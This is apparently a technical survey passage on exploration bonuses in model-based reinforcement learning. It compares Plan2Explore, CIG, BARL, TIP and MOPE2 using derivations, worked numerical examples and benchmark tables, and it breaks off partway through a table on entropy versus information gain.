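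The agent was tested on 20 simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with only images as input and three random seeds. It explored for 3.5 million steps without task reward. It then received a reward function and trained a policy for the task in imagination, without further practice in the environment.

| Data collected by | Average score over 20 tasks |
|---|---|
| Dreamer, with task reward throughout | 695 |
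| Plan2Explore | 564 |
| Prediction-error bonus | 489 |
| Random actions | 342 |

Results on individual tasks varied widely around the average. Among the three agents without task reward, Plan2Explore did best on ten tasks, prediction error on six and random actions on four. On the harder of two tasks that involve turning an object with a finger, random actions scored 464 and Plan2Explore 271. On a task that involves making a four-legged robot walk, Plan2Explore scored 183 and Dreamer 921.

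Sekar and colleagues also isolated the benefit of planning by building a version of the agent that used the same disagreement bonus but could plan only one step beyond the recorded data. It scored 701 on swinging up a pole on a cart, close to the full agent's 760. But it scored only 9 on the running cheetah and 1 on the pendulum, compared with the full agent's 784 and 793. Those two tasks need a long, coordinated movement before anything new happens.

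### The information in a whole rollout

Plan2Explore adds up the disagreement at each step of an imagined trajectory, or rollout. Joseph and colleagues describe how this can go wrong in a maze, where a rollout can stay around one uncertain junction and collect the full bonus at every step, leaving other corridors unexplored.

The chain rule of mutual information gives the correct accounting:

I(f; y₁, …, y_T | D) = Σₜ I(f; yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, D).

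Here yₜ is the state that step t leads to, and T is the length of the rollout. Each term is the information step t would add to the past data D and to what the rollout has already revealed. In the earlier example of two visits to the same point, the terms are 2.31 and 0.34 nats, whereas the OPAX bound counts 2.31 twice. An earlier method, TIP, computes such terms with GPs for low-dimensional states. With deep networks they are intractable, because each term requires an average over all the networks that are plausible given the data.

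Joseph and colleagues make three approximations:

1. A small number M of separately trained networks represents the whole distribution of plausible dynamics, each with probability 1/M. In the experiments M is 5.
2. Each network's prediction is Gaussian, with the same noise variance s² in all d latent dimensions, and all the networks make their predictions along one fixed imagined trajectory.
3. A single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance replaces the resulting mixture of M Gaussians.

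After the first two, the only unknown is which of the five networks produced the trajectory, and the information gain is the entropy of the mixture minus a constant. The third turns that entropy into an upper bound, for the same reason as in the OPAX proof:

H(y₁, …, y_T) ≤ ½ log|2πe(C + s²I)|.

The matrix C describes how the five predictions vary around their average, across all steps and all latent dimensions.

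### The rank limit and the trace reduction

This bound does not work well as a reward. Let δₖ(t) be the difference between network k's prediction at step t and the average prediction. A CIG rollout has 15 steps and, for images, 1,536 latent dimensions, so each network contributes a vector of 23,040 differences. The five vectors are differences from their own average, so they add up to zero and any four determine the fifth. The rank of C, the number of independent directions in which the networks disagree, is therefore at most M − 1 = 4.

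The information gain is likewise limited, because learning which of five equally likely networks is right provides at most ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats. If the first step of a rollout clearly separates the five predictions, it provides nearly all of this, and the other 14 steps add almost nothing. The real agent would still have plenty to learn, since none of its five networks is exactly right.

Joseph and colleagues get around the limit by reducing C to a much smaller matrix K with one row and one column per step:

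K(j, t) = (1/M) Σₖ δₖ(j) · δₖ(t).

The diagonal entry K(t, t) is the total disagreement at step t, as in Plan2Explore. The other entries measure overlap, which is large when the same networks deviate in the same direction at both steps. Each entry is the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of one d × d block of C, so they call this the trace reduction. The rank of K can reach the smaller of T and (M − 1)d, here the smaller of 15 and 6,144, so every step can contribute something new. The objective becomes

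log|K + s²d·I|,

where s²d is the noise variance added up over the latent dimensions.

The trace reduction loses the formal upper bound because it can raise or lower the log-determinant, depending on the structure of C. The result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information gain. Joseph and colleagues prove two weaker properties: adding disagreement never lowers the objective, and returns diminish as the steps of a rollout begin to repeat one another.

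The reduction also changes when two steps count as redundant. Suppose one of the five networks disagrees with the others about a door at the first step and about a key at the second, and the door and the key occupy different latent dimensions. If one network had to be right about everything, seeing the door would also reveal which prediction about the key was correct. In K, the overlap between the two steps is zero, so both count in full toward the score. This seems better for a real agent, because a network that is right about doors may well be wrong about keys.

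### A reward for each step

A policy needs a separate reward for each step. The Cholesky factorisation supplies one by writing K + s²d·I as LLᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal. The log-determinant is then the sum of 2 log L(t, t) over the steps, and each of these terms depends only on step t and the steps before it. Written out, the reward is

rₜ = log( K(t, t) + s²d − **k**ᵀ K̃⁻¹ **k** ),

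where **k** lists the overlaps between step t and the earlier steps, and K̃ is the part of K + s²d·I that belongs to those earlier steps. The formula has the same form as the GP variance, with K as the kernel and s²d as the noise. It takes the disagreement at step t, subtracts whatever the earlier steps would already explain, adds the noise and takes the logarithm.

For example, a rollout may have two steps with a disagreement of 1 at each and a noise term, or ridge, of 0.1. The first step earns log 1.1 ≈ 0.10. If the overlap is 0.9, the second earns

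log(1.1 − 0.9²/1.1) = log 0.364 ≈ −1.01.

The reward can be negative even when the agent gains information, because a step without any disagreement would earn log 0.1 ≈ −2.30. Subtracting this value from the reward and halving the result gives the information gain in the usual Gaussian formula. The agent's training later subtracts the average reward, which removes any constant offset.

| Overlap with step 1 | CIG reward for step 2 | Equivalent gain (nats) | Disagreement alone |
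|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.14 | 1.08 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −1.01 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 1 (an exact repeat) | −1.66 | 0.32 | 1 |

A step that overlaps moderately with an earlier one keeps most of its value, but a near-repeat loses much of it. With an overlap of 0.9, the first step explains about 74% of the disagreement at the second. Overlaps were smaller in real training. In a maze task, earlier steps came to explain 10–25% of the disagreement at the most uncertain steps, and close to none in familiar areas.

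The agent estimates s² from the errors of the average prediction on its training data. Some of that error comes from what the ensemble has not yet learned, so the estimate tends to be too high, which weakens the correction for overlap. The extra calculation adds less than 1% to Plan2Explore's computation but about 10% to its running time. The correction covers only the 15 imagined steps. If the agent returns to a place it visited 100 real steps earlier, the bonus there falls only after the ensemble has trained on that visit.

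### How well a few networks represent what is unknown

Both Plan2Explore and CIG assume that a few trained networks can represent all the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes the members of an ensemble as approximate samples from the posterior, the distribution over models given the data, and says the approximation should improve with more members. In *Implicit Generative Modeling for Efficient Exploration*, Ratzlaff, Bai and colleagues (2020) object that random starting weights and resampled data do not necessarily produce such samples, and that each additional sample requires training another network. They instead trained a generator, a network that turns random numbers into the weights of a dynamics model and can produce any number of models. Their method needed less data than the ensemble methods on three exploration tasks.

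Adding members to an ensemble may not bring its variance closer to a GP's. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) analyses random-feature models, a simplified kind of neural network, with more parameters than data points. An infinite ensemble of these models is equivalent to a single infinitely wide model, and the variance among its members generally differs from a GP's.

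CIG also needs more from its ensemble than Plan2Explore does, because its correction depends on how predictions at different steps vary together. In *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), an ensemble of 100 networks made worse joint predictions about sets of images than a single network with a small added component. That network and its addition together had fewer parameters than two members of the ensemble. This result from image classification is only indirect evidence about rollouts, but it suggests that five networks may give only a rough estimate of the overlaps.

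Disagreement also becomes less informative further into a rollout. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three predictors on a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block, and compared their disagreement with the actual error in the block's position. The rank correlation was 0.56 one step ahead, but had fallen to 0.22 by step 15 of an imagined rollout, the length CIG uses. When they made the floor slippery, the error almost tripled but the disagreement fell by about a quarter, because the networks did not account for how the block had been moving. An exploring agent could likewise receive little bonus in places that look familiar but behave differently. Khan and Šiljak tested only one task with lightly trained networks, and did not retrain them on new experience as an exploring agent would.

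### Twelve tasks without a task reward

Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other bonuses, all on DreamerV2, a later version of Dreamer. The six were Plan2Explore, ICM, RND, E3B, the product of E3B and Plan2Explore, and APT, which rewards states far from their nearest neighbours and so favours spreading visits evenly. Every method ran with five seeds on each task and received only images and its own bonus.

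Six of the tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with a new layout in every episode. The measure there was the number of episodes the agent happened to solve while exploring. The other six, from OGBench, involve a four-legged robot in a maze or a robot arm at a table. For these, the measure was the share of positions, arrangements or sub-tasks that the agent reached. Five of the twelve tasks are noisy-television versions of others, in which one of the agent's actions redraws part of the image in random colours.

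| Task | Clean version | Noisy version |
|---|---|---|
| Seven rooms in a row | CIG has about ten times Plan2Explore's successes | CIG first, Plan2Explore second, the rest near zero |
| Corridor with a locked door | CIG and APT level, Plan2Explore close at the end | as above |
| Obstructed maze | APT has about twice CIG's successes | as above |
| Robot in a maze | CIG reaches its full coverage first | CIG keeps nearly all its coverage, Plan2Explore loses some |
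| Three cubes | CIG leads by its widest margin on the robot tasks | none |
| Nine-button puzzle | CIG, APT and ICM about level, Plan2Explore behind | the E3B–Plan2Explore product first |
| Table with drawer and window | Plan2Explore and RND finish before CIG | none |

Joseph and colleagues scaled each task's scores by the best result on that task, then averaged the middle half of the scores, which limits the influence of extreme runs. CIG had the highest average, and its confidence interval did not overlap any rival's. On a randomly chosen task, its estimated probability of beating any given rival was more than 0.79.

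The comparison with Plan2Explore is the best controlled, because both methods used the same ensemble and settings. CIG's advantage was largest in the robot maze and with the three cubes, where successive steps often reveal the same thing, such as how the robot's own legs or arm move. It had no advantage at the table with the drawer and window, where most methods soon found everything. The other methods ran with the default settings from their original papers. E3B, which finished last overall, was at a particular disadvantage because it relies on long real episodes and here had only 15 imagined steps.

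APT's success in the obstructed maze fits the task, which requires reaching objects scattered over a wide area. E3B also visited a wide range of cells but solved few episodes, so spreading out did not help in general. In the clean button puzzle, APT matched CIG's coverage but pressed buttons about ten times as often. The product of E3B and Plan2Explore did better in the noisy puzzle than in the clean one, a result Joseph and colleagues cannot explain.

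The ablations used only the robot maze. Without the trace reduction, coverage stopped growing early and never recovered, as expected from the rank limit. Without the correction for overlap, the agent still learned steadily but more slowly. Removing the noise term as well made no clear difference.

### An independent comparison of 24 bonuses

These tests measure where an agent goes, not how useful its world model is afterwards. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) examined how useful the world model was for 24 intrinsic rewards, including CIG, on DreamerV3 and two variants. On 25 control tasks with joint sensors instead of images, CIG was among the best, performing about as well as plain disagreement. Over a broader set of nine settings, it fell behind simpler methods.

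| Intrinsic reward | Mean gain over nine settings |
|---|---|
| NGU (RND multiplied by novelty within the episode) | 23.8% |
| RND | 20.1% |
| Plain ensemble disagreement | 19.8% |
| MAX (another ensemble estimate of information gain) | 18.0% |
| Plain prediction error | 17.7% |
| CIG | 10.7% |

Keller and colleagues conclude that more elaborate uncertainty estimates do not guarantee better world models. Their results also weaken the case against multiplying two kinds of novelty together. The product of E3B and Plan2Explore did worse overall than Plan2Explore alone in the CIG tests, but NGU, which also multiplies two kinds of novelty, improved on RND in Keller and colleagues' tests. NGU was strongest in Craftax, a game of gathering materials and making tools. An agent that explored with NGU and then practised the task for 500,000 steps scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that had only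 practised.

The two studies differ in their tasks and in what they measure, so neither refutes the other. RND came second in this table but solved almost no episodes in the noisy grid worlds, and Keller and colleagues' tasks had no such distractors. CIG's clearest advantage is in covering environments where successive steps reveal mostly the same information, but the larger comparison provides no evidence that this coverage reliably makes later tasks easier to learn.

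## Seeking only the information a task needs

OPAX and CIG explore without a specific task, which makes sense if the model will be used for many tasks later. But if an agent has only one task, much of what it could learn about the dynamics would never change what it does, and exploring this way would waste some of its observations, which is a problem when they are hard to obtain.

Two Gaussian-process methods try to collect only the information a task needs. *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mehta, Paria, et al., 2021) introduced BARL (Bayesian Active Reinforcement Learning) for agents that can query a simulator at any state and action. *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory* (Mehta, Char, et al., 2022) introduced TIP (Trajectory Information Planning) for agents that must first reach a state by acting. Both methods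 score an observation by how much it would reveal about the best trajectory for the task.

### Knowledge that never affects the task

Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson (2023), in *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems*, give an example with twelve unknown numbers. A point moves along a line according to

x′ = a₁x + a₂u + a₃φ₁(x) + … + a₁₂φ₁₀(x) + w,

where x′ is the next position, u is the agent's push and w is noise. Each φᵢ is a narrow bump that is zero except within 0.1 of its centre. The agent knows where the bumps are but not the coefficients a₁ to a₁₂. Its task is to hold the point at the centre of the first bump. Good control depends on a₃ but not on a₄ to a₁₂, because a well-controlled point stays clear of the other nine bumps.

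Random pushes almost never brought the point to the first bump. A second method planned its exploration but tried to estimate all twelve coefficients equally well, so it spent much of its effort on the nine irrelevant ones. Neither learned a good controller. A third method, which weighted the error in each coefficient by its effect on the task, soon found a near-optimal controller. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, for systems of this form, the third method's loss shrinks at nearly the best rate any method could achieve.

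*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) had already shown the same contrast in a control problem with two unknown parameters, only one of which mattered for the task. A standard exploration bonus could not distinguish the two and chose between them at random, while a controller that accounted for its future trajectories ignored the irrelevant one completely.

### The optimal trajectory as the target

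BARL and TIP do not need a list of relevant parameters. They define relevance through the optimal trajectory τ*, the sequence of states that the best policy would visit under the true dynamics. The best policy itself would be a poor target because a policy specifies an action for every state, including states the agent would never enter during the task. Determining it completely would again require exploring everywhere.

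The information gain about τ* from trying a state and action z and observing the next state y is

I(τ*; y | D) = H(τ* | D) − E[H(τ* | y, D)].

Three things make τ* uncertain: the random starting state, noise in the dynamics, and the agent's ignorance of the dynamics. Data can reduce only the third. The entropy of a whole trajectory is intractable, but by the same symmetry as before, the gain also equals

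I(τ*; y | D) = H(y | D) − E[H(y | τ*, D)].

This is the agent's current uncertainty about the next state minus the uncertainty it expects to have once it knows τ*. It differs from the gain about the dynamics only in the second term, where τ* replaces f. The gain about τ* can never exceed the gain about the dynamics, because an observation can inform the agent about τ* only by informing it about the dynamics.

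### Computing the gain

Neiswanger, Wang and Ermon (2021) introduced the computation in *Bayesian Algorithm Execution* to predict an algorithm's output without collecting all the data it would normally need. One of their examples is finding the shortest path through a road network when measuring each road's cost is expensive. They ran a standard shortest-path algorithm on many plausible sets of costs, then measured where the result would be most informative about the true path. This took between 5 and 547 times fewer measurements than running the algorithm on the real costs. Measuring where the costs were most uncertain wasted measurements away from the path and failed to recover it.

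In BARL, the algorithm is a planner and the unknown function is the dynamics. Each round goes as follows:

1. The agent draws 15 functions from its GP. Each is a complete candidate for the dynamics, consistent with the data so far.
2. It plans in each function as if that function were the true dynamics. The planner searches for a sequence of actions with a high task reward, carries out the first few in the imagined environment and replans. This gives 15 samples of τ*.
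3. For each sample, it adds the imagined transitions to the GP's data as if they were noiseless observations.
4. It scores 1,000 candidate pairs of state and action, queries the simulator at the best one, and adds the real result to its data.

For one dimension of the state, the score in step 4 is

(1/n) Σⱼ ½ log[ (σ²(z) + s²) / (σⱼ²(z) + s²) ],

where n is the number of sampled trajectories, σ²(z) is the present epistemic variance, and σⱼ²(z) is the variance after adding trajectory j. The agent sums this over the dimensions. Each imagined trajectory affects the score only through the places it visits.

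### A field that no good route crosses

Suppose a rover has to drive ten metres east as fast as it can. Its top speed is one metre per second, and it does not know how much the ground will slow it down. Even on the worst ground its model still allows, the direct route takes 12 seconds. A large unexplored field begins six metres north of the direct line. Driving to the edge of the field and then to the goal covers at least 2√(5² + 6²) ≈ 15.6 metres, which takes at least 15.6 seconds even on perfect ground, so the fastest route does not enter the field.

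Suppose the GP has a length-scale of two metres, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. With no data nearby, the gain about the dynamics is 2.31 nats both at the midpoint of the direct line and anywhere in the field. To find the gain about τ*, suppose the rover samples three routes and, for simplicity, count only the nearest point on each.

| Sampled route | Variance left at the midpoint | Gain at the midpoint (nats) |
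|---|---|---|
| through the midpoint | 0 | 2.31 |
| one metre south of it | 0.221 | 0.74 |
| three metres south of it | 0.895 | 0.06 |

The average gain at the midpoint is about 1.03 nats. The edge of the field is three length-scales from the nearest route, so knowing that route would lower the variance there only from 1 to 0.9999. The average gain there is below 0.0001 nats, although the model's uncertainty in the field is at its maximum. An agent that sought information about the dynamics would explore the whole field.

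### What the approximation leaves out

Step 3 treats τ* as a set of transitions and ignores that it is optimal. If the best route avoids a road, that road must be slower, and exact conditioning would take this into account.

Suppose a familiar road takes ten minutes, and an unexplored one takes five minutes with probability 0.1 and twenty otherwise. Knowing the best route would reveal the new road's travel time, so the exact gain from trying that road is the full entropy of its travel time, 0.33 nats. In the approximation, a sampled route removes uncertainty about the new road only if it uses that road. On average a tenth of them do, so the expected score is 0.03 nats. With 15 samples, there is about a 21% chance that none uses the new road, which makes the score zero. The agent draws fresh samples every round, so it would probably sample a route that uses the new road later. Neiswanger and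 colleagues describe a method that conditions on the algorithm's output, but it may need many more samples.

### Planning to reach the informative states

Resetting a simulator to any state is often impossible, and a real machine never allows it. A TIP agent therefore plans a sequence of actions and scores all the observations it would make along the way. Adding up their separate scores would count shared information repeatedly, as the OPAX bound does. TIP uses the joint gain instead:

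I(τ*; Y | D) ≈ ½ [ log|Σ| − (1/n) Σⱼ log|Σⱼ| ].

Y is the set of next states the plan would produce, Σ is the covariance matrix of the GP's predictions for them, and Σⱼ is the same matrix after adding sampled trajectory j to the data.

The agent first plans for task reward in each sampled function, which produces the 15 versions of τ*. It then searches for the actions with the highest joint information gain about these trajectories, carries out the first action, adds the result to its data and repeats. While exploring, it does not try to collect reward. It uses the reward function only to determine which trajectories are optimal, so TIP needs no weight between reward and uncertainty. At test time, the agent plans for reward alone.

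### How many samples the methods needed

Mehta and colleagues tested BARL on five simulated tasks. In the lava task, an agent has to find a narrow safe path between two pools of lava, and in the plasma task it has to hold the pressure in a fusion reactor at a target. They counted a task as solved when an agent scored as well as the same planner given the true dynamics. The table gives the median number of observed transitions over five seeds. PETS plans for reward with an ensemble of neural networks, and SAC is a standard model-free method.

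| Task | BARL | Query the most uncertain point | Plan for reward, same GP | PETS | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava path | 11 | 41 | 41 | 600 | unsolved |
| Pendulum | 16 | 46 | 46 | 5,200 | 6,000 |
| Pole on a cart | 91 | 121 | 161 | 1,625 | 31,000 |
| Plasma pressure | 96 | unsolved | 36 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Two-joint arm | 251 | unsolved | 751 | 700 | 23,000 |

PETS needed up to 325 times as many samples as BARL, but much of that gap comes from BARL's use of a GP. An agent that used the same GP but planned for reward needed about two to four times as many samples as BARL on four tasks, and fewer than BARL on the plasma task. That agent also had to collect its data in episodes, while BARL could query any state. The fairest test of BARL's information target is therefore the comparison with a method that queried the most uncertain point, which could also query any state and failed on two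 tasks.

The TIP experiments separate the effects more clearly, because the first four methods below share a GP and a planner and all collect data by acting. In the plasma tasks, the true dynamics are neural networks trained on 1,479 past discharges of the DIII-D reactor in San Diego.

| Task | TIP | Scores summed per step | Joint uncertainty about dynamics | Plan for reward | PETS | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
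| Pendulum | 21 | 36 | 36 | 46 | 5,600 | 21 |
| Pole on a cart | 131 | 141 | 161 | 201 | 1,630 | 111 |
| Plasma pressure | 46 | 76 | 276 | 76 | 330 | 186 |
| Plasma pressure and rotation | 201 | over 500 | over 500 | over 500 | 400 | over 500 |
| Two-joint arm | 251 | over 400 | over 1,000 | 751 | 700 | 251 |

With five seeds, the difference between 131 and 141 means little, but TIP was the fastest of the first four methods on every task. Exploring the dynamics in general helped on the two simplest tasks, but on the plasma-pressure and arm tasks it was worse than planning for reward with no exploration bonus.

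BARL did worse than TIP on both plasma tasks, even though it could directly query states that TIP had to travel to. Mehta and colleagues suggest that BARL's search was too crude, because it picks the best of a random set of points, while TIP's planner improves its action sequences step by step. On the tasks where TIP did better, it also gained more information per action.

A version of TIP that plans once and then carries out the whole sequence also did well on three tasks with fixed starting states. On the lava path, it needed 41 samples, while planning for reward and exploring the dynamics each needed 101.

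*Poke and Strike* (2025) reports a similar contrast for a robot that learns the physical properties of its task before attempting it. With a task-agnostic exploration reward, the robot succeeded in the exploration phase 91.7% of the time but in the task only 47.3% of the time. With a reward based on how much each property affected the task, the rates were 92.3% and 90.1%.

### A model that is good in only a few places

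Seeking only the information a task needs takes fewer samples, but it leaves the model less accurate elsewhere. In one run on the two-joint arm, Mehta and colleagues compared BARL's model with one built by querying the most uncertain points. BARL's model had much larger errors on random states and actions, but much smaller errors on those the planner used. TIP's models show the same pattern.

Such a model is likely to work poorly for a different task. Neither paper tests this directly, but the optimal trajectory depends on the reward function and the starting states, and changing either can move the trajectory into regions the agent had no reason to explore. The rover would have no data about the field if its next goal lay there. If the designers know the range of possible goals, they can include the goal in the state, as in the arm task, where each episode has a new target. The agent then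 seeks information for the whole range, though this reduces the saving.

*Near-optimal Policy Identification in Active Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the starting states can matter. Its method queries a simulator in the states where the value of the best action is most uncertain, and its guarantee covers every starting state. On a task involving plasma pressure and rotation, the method scored 15.2 from the usual starting states, while a version of LSVI-UCB trained from those states scored 17.8. From shifted starting states, the method scored 14.3 and LSVI-UCB scored 10.1. Li and colleagues did not test BARL or TIP, but like LSVI-UCB, those methods concentrate on what is reachable from the usual starting states.

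### Computing time, rewards and planners

Each TIP decision requires 15 sampled plans and 15 enlarged GPs. A decision took about 22 seconds on the simpler plasma task and seven minutes on the arm, so collecting the arm's 251 samples at that rate would take about 30 hours. This can still be worthwhile when data are slow to obtain. According to Mehta and colleagues, simulating 200 milliseconds of plasma can take up to an hour. The largest tasks had only ten state dimensions and two actions, far fewer than the image-based tasks in *CIG*.

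Both methods also assume that the agent knows the reward function, because it has to evaluate imagined trajectories. An agent that finds a sparse reward only by chance could not compute τ*. Mehta and colleagues say that the agent could learn an unknown reward function too, but they do not test this.

Mehta and colleagues tested BARL with weaker planners for sampling trajectories but kept the full planner for the final evaluation. Performance hardly changed, except on the arm when they reduced the planner to a simple random search. Evidently, an imperfect trajectory can still pass through the right region.

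### A version fast enough for a moving vehicle

*Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Aoki, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that chooses informative actions without sampling functions and planning in each one. The controller drives a simulated off-road vehicle and uses GPs to learn how the terrain alters the vehicle's motion. Twenty times a second, it evaluates 32 possible action sequences. For each, it calculates how much an observation early in the sequence would reduce the GP's variance at a later point. It multiplies this reduction by a weight that is larger for sequences with a low task cost, then subtracts a scaled version of the result from that cost. Unlike TIP, the controller therefore keeps pursuing the goal while it learns.

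The table shows how often the vehicle reached its goal within ten seconds, over 135 runs per method.

| Method | Frequent model updates | Infrequent updates |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Learning without an exploration bonus | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Joint information about the dynamics | 65.2% | 68.9% |
| Task-oriented score without the task weight | 77.0% | 67.4% |
| Full task-oriented score | 91.9% | 95.6% |

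Only the full method did better than not learning at all. Aoki and colleagues suggest that a model trained in the wrong places can make corrections that are worse than none. The simulated terrain effects were noise-free and fairly simple, so the test is weak evidence about real ground. Still, the bonus for information about the dynamics did not consistently improve on passive learning, even though it used the same joint formula that gives a GP's exact information gain along a trajectory.

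## Adding predictive entropy to task reward when learning stalls

Many model-based agents have no exploration bonus and simply plan for task reward from the start. They often learn quickly at first, then stop improving although they go on collecting data. Tingwu Wang and colleagues named this problem the dynamics bottleneck in their 2019 benchmark of model-based methods. (The term has nothing to do with the Dynamic Bottleneck.)

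MOPE2 (MOdel-based Progressive Entropy-based Exploration), a 2020 method, was an early attempt to get past a plateau in learning. It adds the entropy of the predicted next state to the task reward. This raised scores on simulated robots, but entropy includes the noise that information gain subtracts, so in other environments the bonus can lead the agent towards noise instead of anything it could learn.

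### How a planner can preserve its own mistakes

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) introduced PETS, the ensemble planner that served as a baseline for BARL and TIP, and reported final performance comparable to that of model-free methods. In *Planning with Exploration* (2020), which introduced MOPE2, Xiyao Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested PETS and three other model-based methods in longer runs of a million steps on four simulated walking and running tasks. All four model-based methods had levelled off by about 400,000 steps, while two model-free methods kept improving and overtook them. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same general pattern, in which agents with learned models need fewer samples but end with lower scores.

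Xiyao Wang and colleagues trace the plateau to errors in the total reward the model predicts for a plan. In their example with twelve candidate plans, these errors change the ranking, and the agent picks the seventh plan although the sixth is best. Once the policy has settled on a mediocre behaviour, the agent mostly collects more data on that behaviour, and neither the model nor the policy improves.

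This mainly preserves underestimates of reward. Suppose a robot's shuffling gait earns 100 points per episode, and a running gait it has never tried would earn 150. If the model predicts 120 points for hopping, which really earns 60, the robot tries hopping and the data correct the model. But if the model predicts 80 for running, the robot never tries it, and more data about shuffling may never correct the prediction.

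Rare events make this worse. *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (Kaushik, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2018) describes a robot arm that earns reward only for opening a drawer. Two well-known methods that plan for reward with Gaussian processes (GPs) would have to open the drawer by chance before their models could predict it opening. Even then, a GP that also estimates the noise level may treat a single unusual transition as an outlier. Kaushik and colleagues therefore train their model on a balanced mixture of rewarded and unrewarded episodes.

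MOPE2's theoretical argument is a bound on the gap between a plan's real and predicted reward. For a plan of 30 steps without discounting, the bound is

30·ε_r + 58·r_max·ε_m,

where ε_r is the largest error in the predicted reward for any state and action, r_max is the largest possible reward, and ε_m measures the error in the predicted next state. Xiyao Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent needs more varied data, because its reward model cannot judge situations it has never seen.

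However, the proof compares the real and predicted next states as if both started from the same previous state. In an imagined plan, each prediction starts from the last one, so errors can accumulate. Allowing for this raises the second coefficient from 58 to as much as 870. The bound also only shows that prediction errors can mislead a planner, not that they cause the plateau.

Learning may also stall for other reasons. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a model with too little capacity or the wrong structure may keep making errors even with infinite data. More exploration would not remove those errors. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the problem to the training objective, which trains a model to fit the data as a whole rather than to be accurate where the task requires it. In its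 experiments, a model's accuracy often did not correlate with the reward the agent earned.

### Entropy inside the planner

MOPE2 uses an ensemble of four neural networks as its dynamics model. Each predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next state, with a mean and a variance for every dimension. A separate network predicts the task reward. The bonus is the entropy of the predicted next state,

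H = (k/2)(ln 2π + 1) + ½ ln|Σ|,

where k is the number of state dimensions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the prediction. The planner scores each imagined plan by the discounted sum of

r_task + η·H

over its steps. At each real step, the agent chooses an action as follows:

1. It draws 500 sequences of 30 actions from a Gaussian distribution.
2. It simulates each sequence with the dynamics model and computes the score.
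3. It moves the Gaussian toward the first actions of the 100 best sequences and repeats the process, up to 20 times.
4. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the state it reaches.

The agent retrains its networks after every 1,000 real steps. Because the bonus is part of the plan's score, the agent can head for uncertain states it has not yet visited.

An untrained model's predictions and entropy estimates are both poor, so MOPE2 introduces the bonus gradually. The weight η is 0 for the first 50,000 steps, then rises linearly to 1 at 300,000 steps and stays there. Xiyao Wang and colleagues call this the progressive exploration mechanism. The schedule depends only on the number of steps, not on how much the agent still has to learn.

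*Planning with Exploration* does not specify how the four predicted Gaussians become a single covariance matrix. The variance of the combined prediction is the average of the four predicted variances plus the variance among the four means, which is the ensemble disagreement. If an implementation averaged only the predicted variances, it would omit this disagreement, and the bonus would mostly reward noise.

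### What MOPE2 achieved

The table gives the final scores on the four main tasks, averaged over eight random seeds. SLBO is another model-based method, and TD3, like SAC, is model-free. HalfCheetah and Cheetah are two versions of the half-cheetah, Ant is a four-legged robot, and Walker2D is a two-legged one.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker2D | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPE2 | 18,470 | 3,441 | 3,544 | 4,388 |
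| PETS | 5,522 | 1,383 | 1,198 | 2,773 |
| SLBO | 9,619 | 2,729 | 2,574 | 1,348 |
| SAC | 16,105 | 4,374 | 4,712 | 4,697 |
| TD3 | 18,884 | 3,253 | 3,980 | 3,743 |

MOPE2 scored 1.6 to 3.3 times as high as PETS. It came close to the best model-free method on HalfCheetah and Cheetah but reached only 75–79% of the best score on the other two tasks. PETS levelled off after 250,000 to 330,000 steps and MOPE2 after 590,000 to 780,000, so the bonus only delayed the plateau.

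MOPE2 had the highest average score in six of the nine other tasks, which had shorter runs. Some of its leads were too small to mean much, such as 200.2 against SAC's 199.4 on balancing a pole. In the seven tasks with runs of 200,000 steps, the schedule never raised η above 0.6.

Poor settings for PETS may explain part of the gap between it and MOPE2. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) tuned the settings of PETS automatically, without adding an exploration bonus. Final scores were about ten times those from experts' hand-chosen settings on HalfCheetah, and 1.5 to 2 times on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Some of the tuned cheetahs learned to cartwheel, which was faster than running, and a few moved so fast that the simulator crashed. A plateau in PETS therefore doesn't prove that the agent needs an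 exploration bonus. However, tuning takes many training runs, and the best settings for one robot did not carry over to another.

The better evidence for the bonus comes from tests that changed only its weight, η. On Ant and Walker2D, performance improved as the maximum η rose toward 1. Raising it further made little difference, except that Ant did worse at 2. An agent that used the bonus at full weight from the start kept improving, but its scores stayed far below those of the agent that used the schedule.

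These tests do not show that the agent was seeking information. Xiyao Wang and colleagues found that MOPE2 took more varied actions than PETS on Ant, but a bonus for almost any kind of variety might have the same effect. They did not compare entropy with ensemble disagreement.

### A noisy state and an unfamiliar one

Xiyao Wang and colleagues write that the entropy reflects both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and they intend the agent to seek both. Two example states show why seeking both differs from seeking information. In state A, the agent knows the dynamics exactly, but the next state contains noise with variance 1. In state B, the noise variance is only 0.01, but the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics has a variance of 0.25. The table applies the earlier Gaussian formulas to a one-dimensional next state, ½ ln(2πe(σ² + s²)) for entropy and ½ ln(1 + σ²/s²) for information gain.

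| State | Epistemic variance σ² | Noise variance s² | Entropy (nats) | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at any time | 0 | 1 | 1.42 | 0 |
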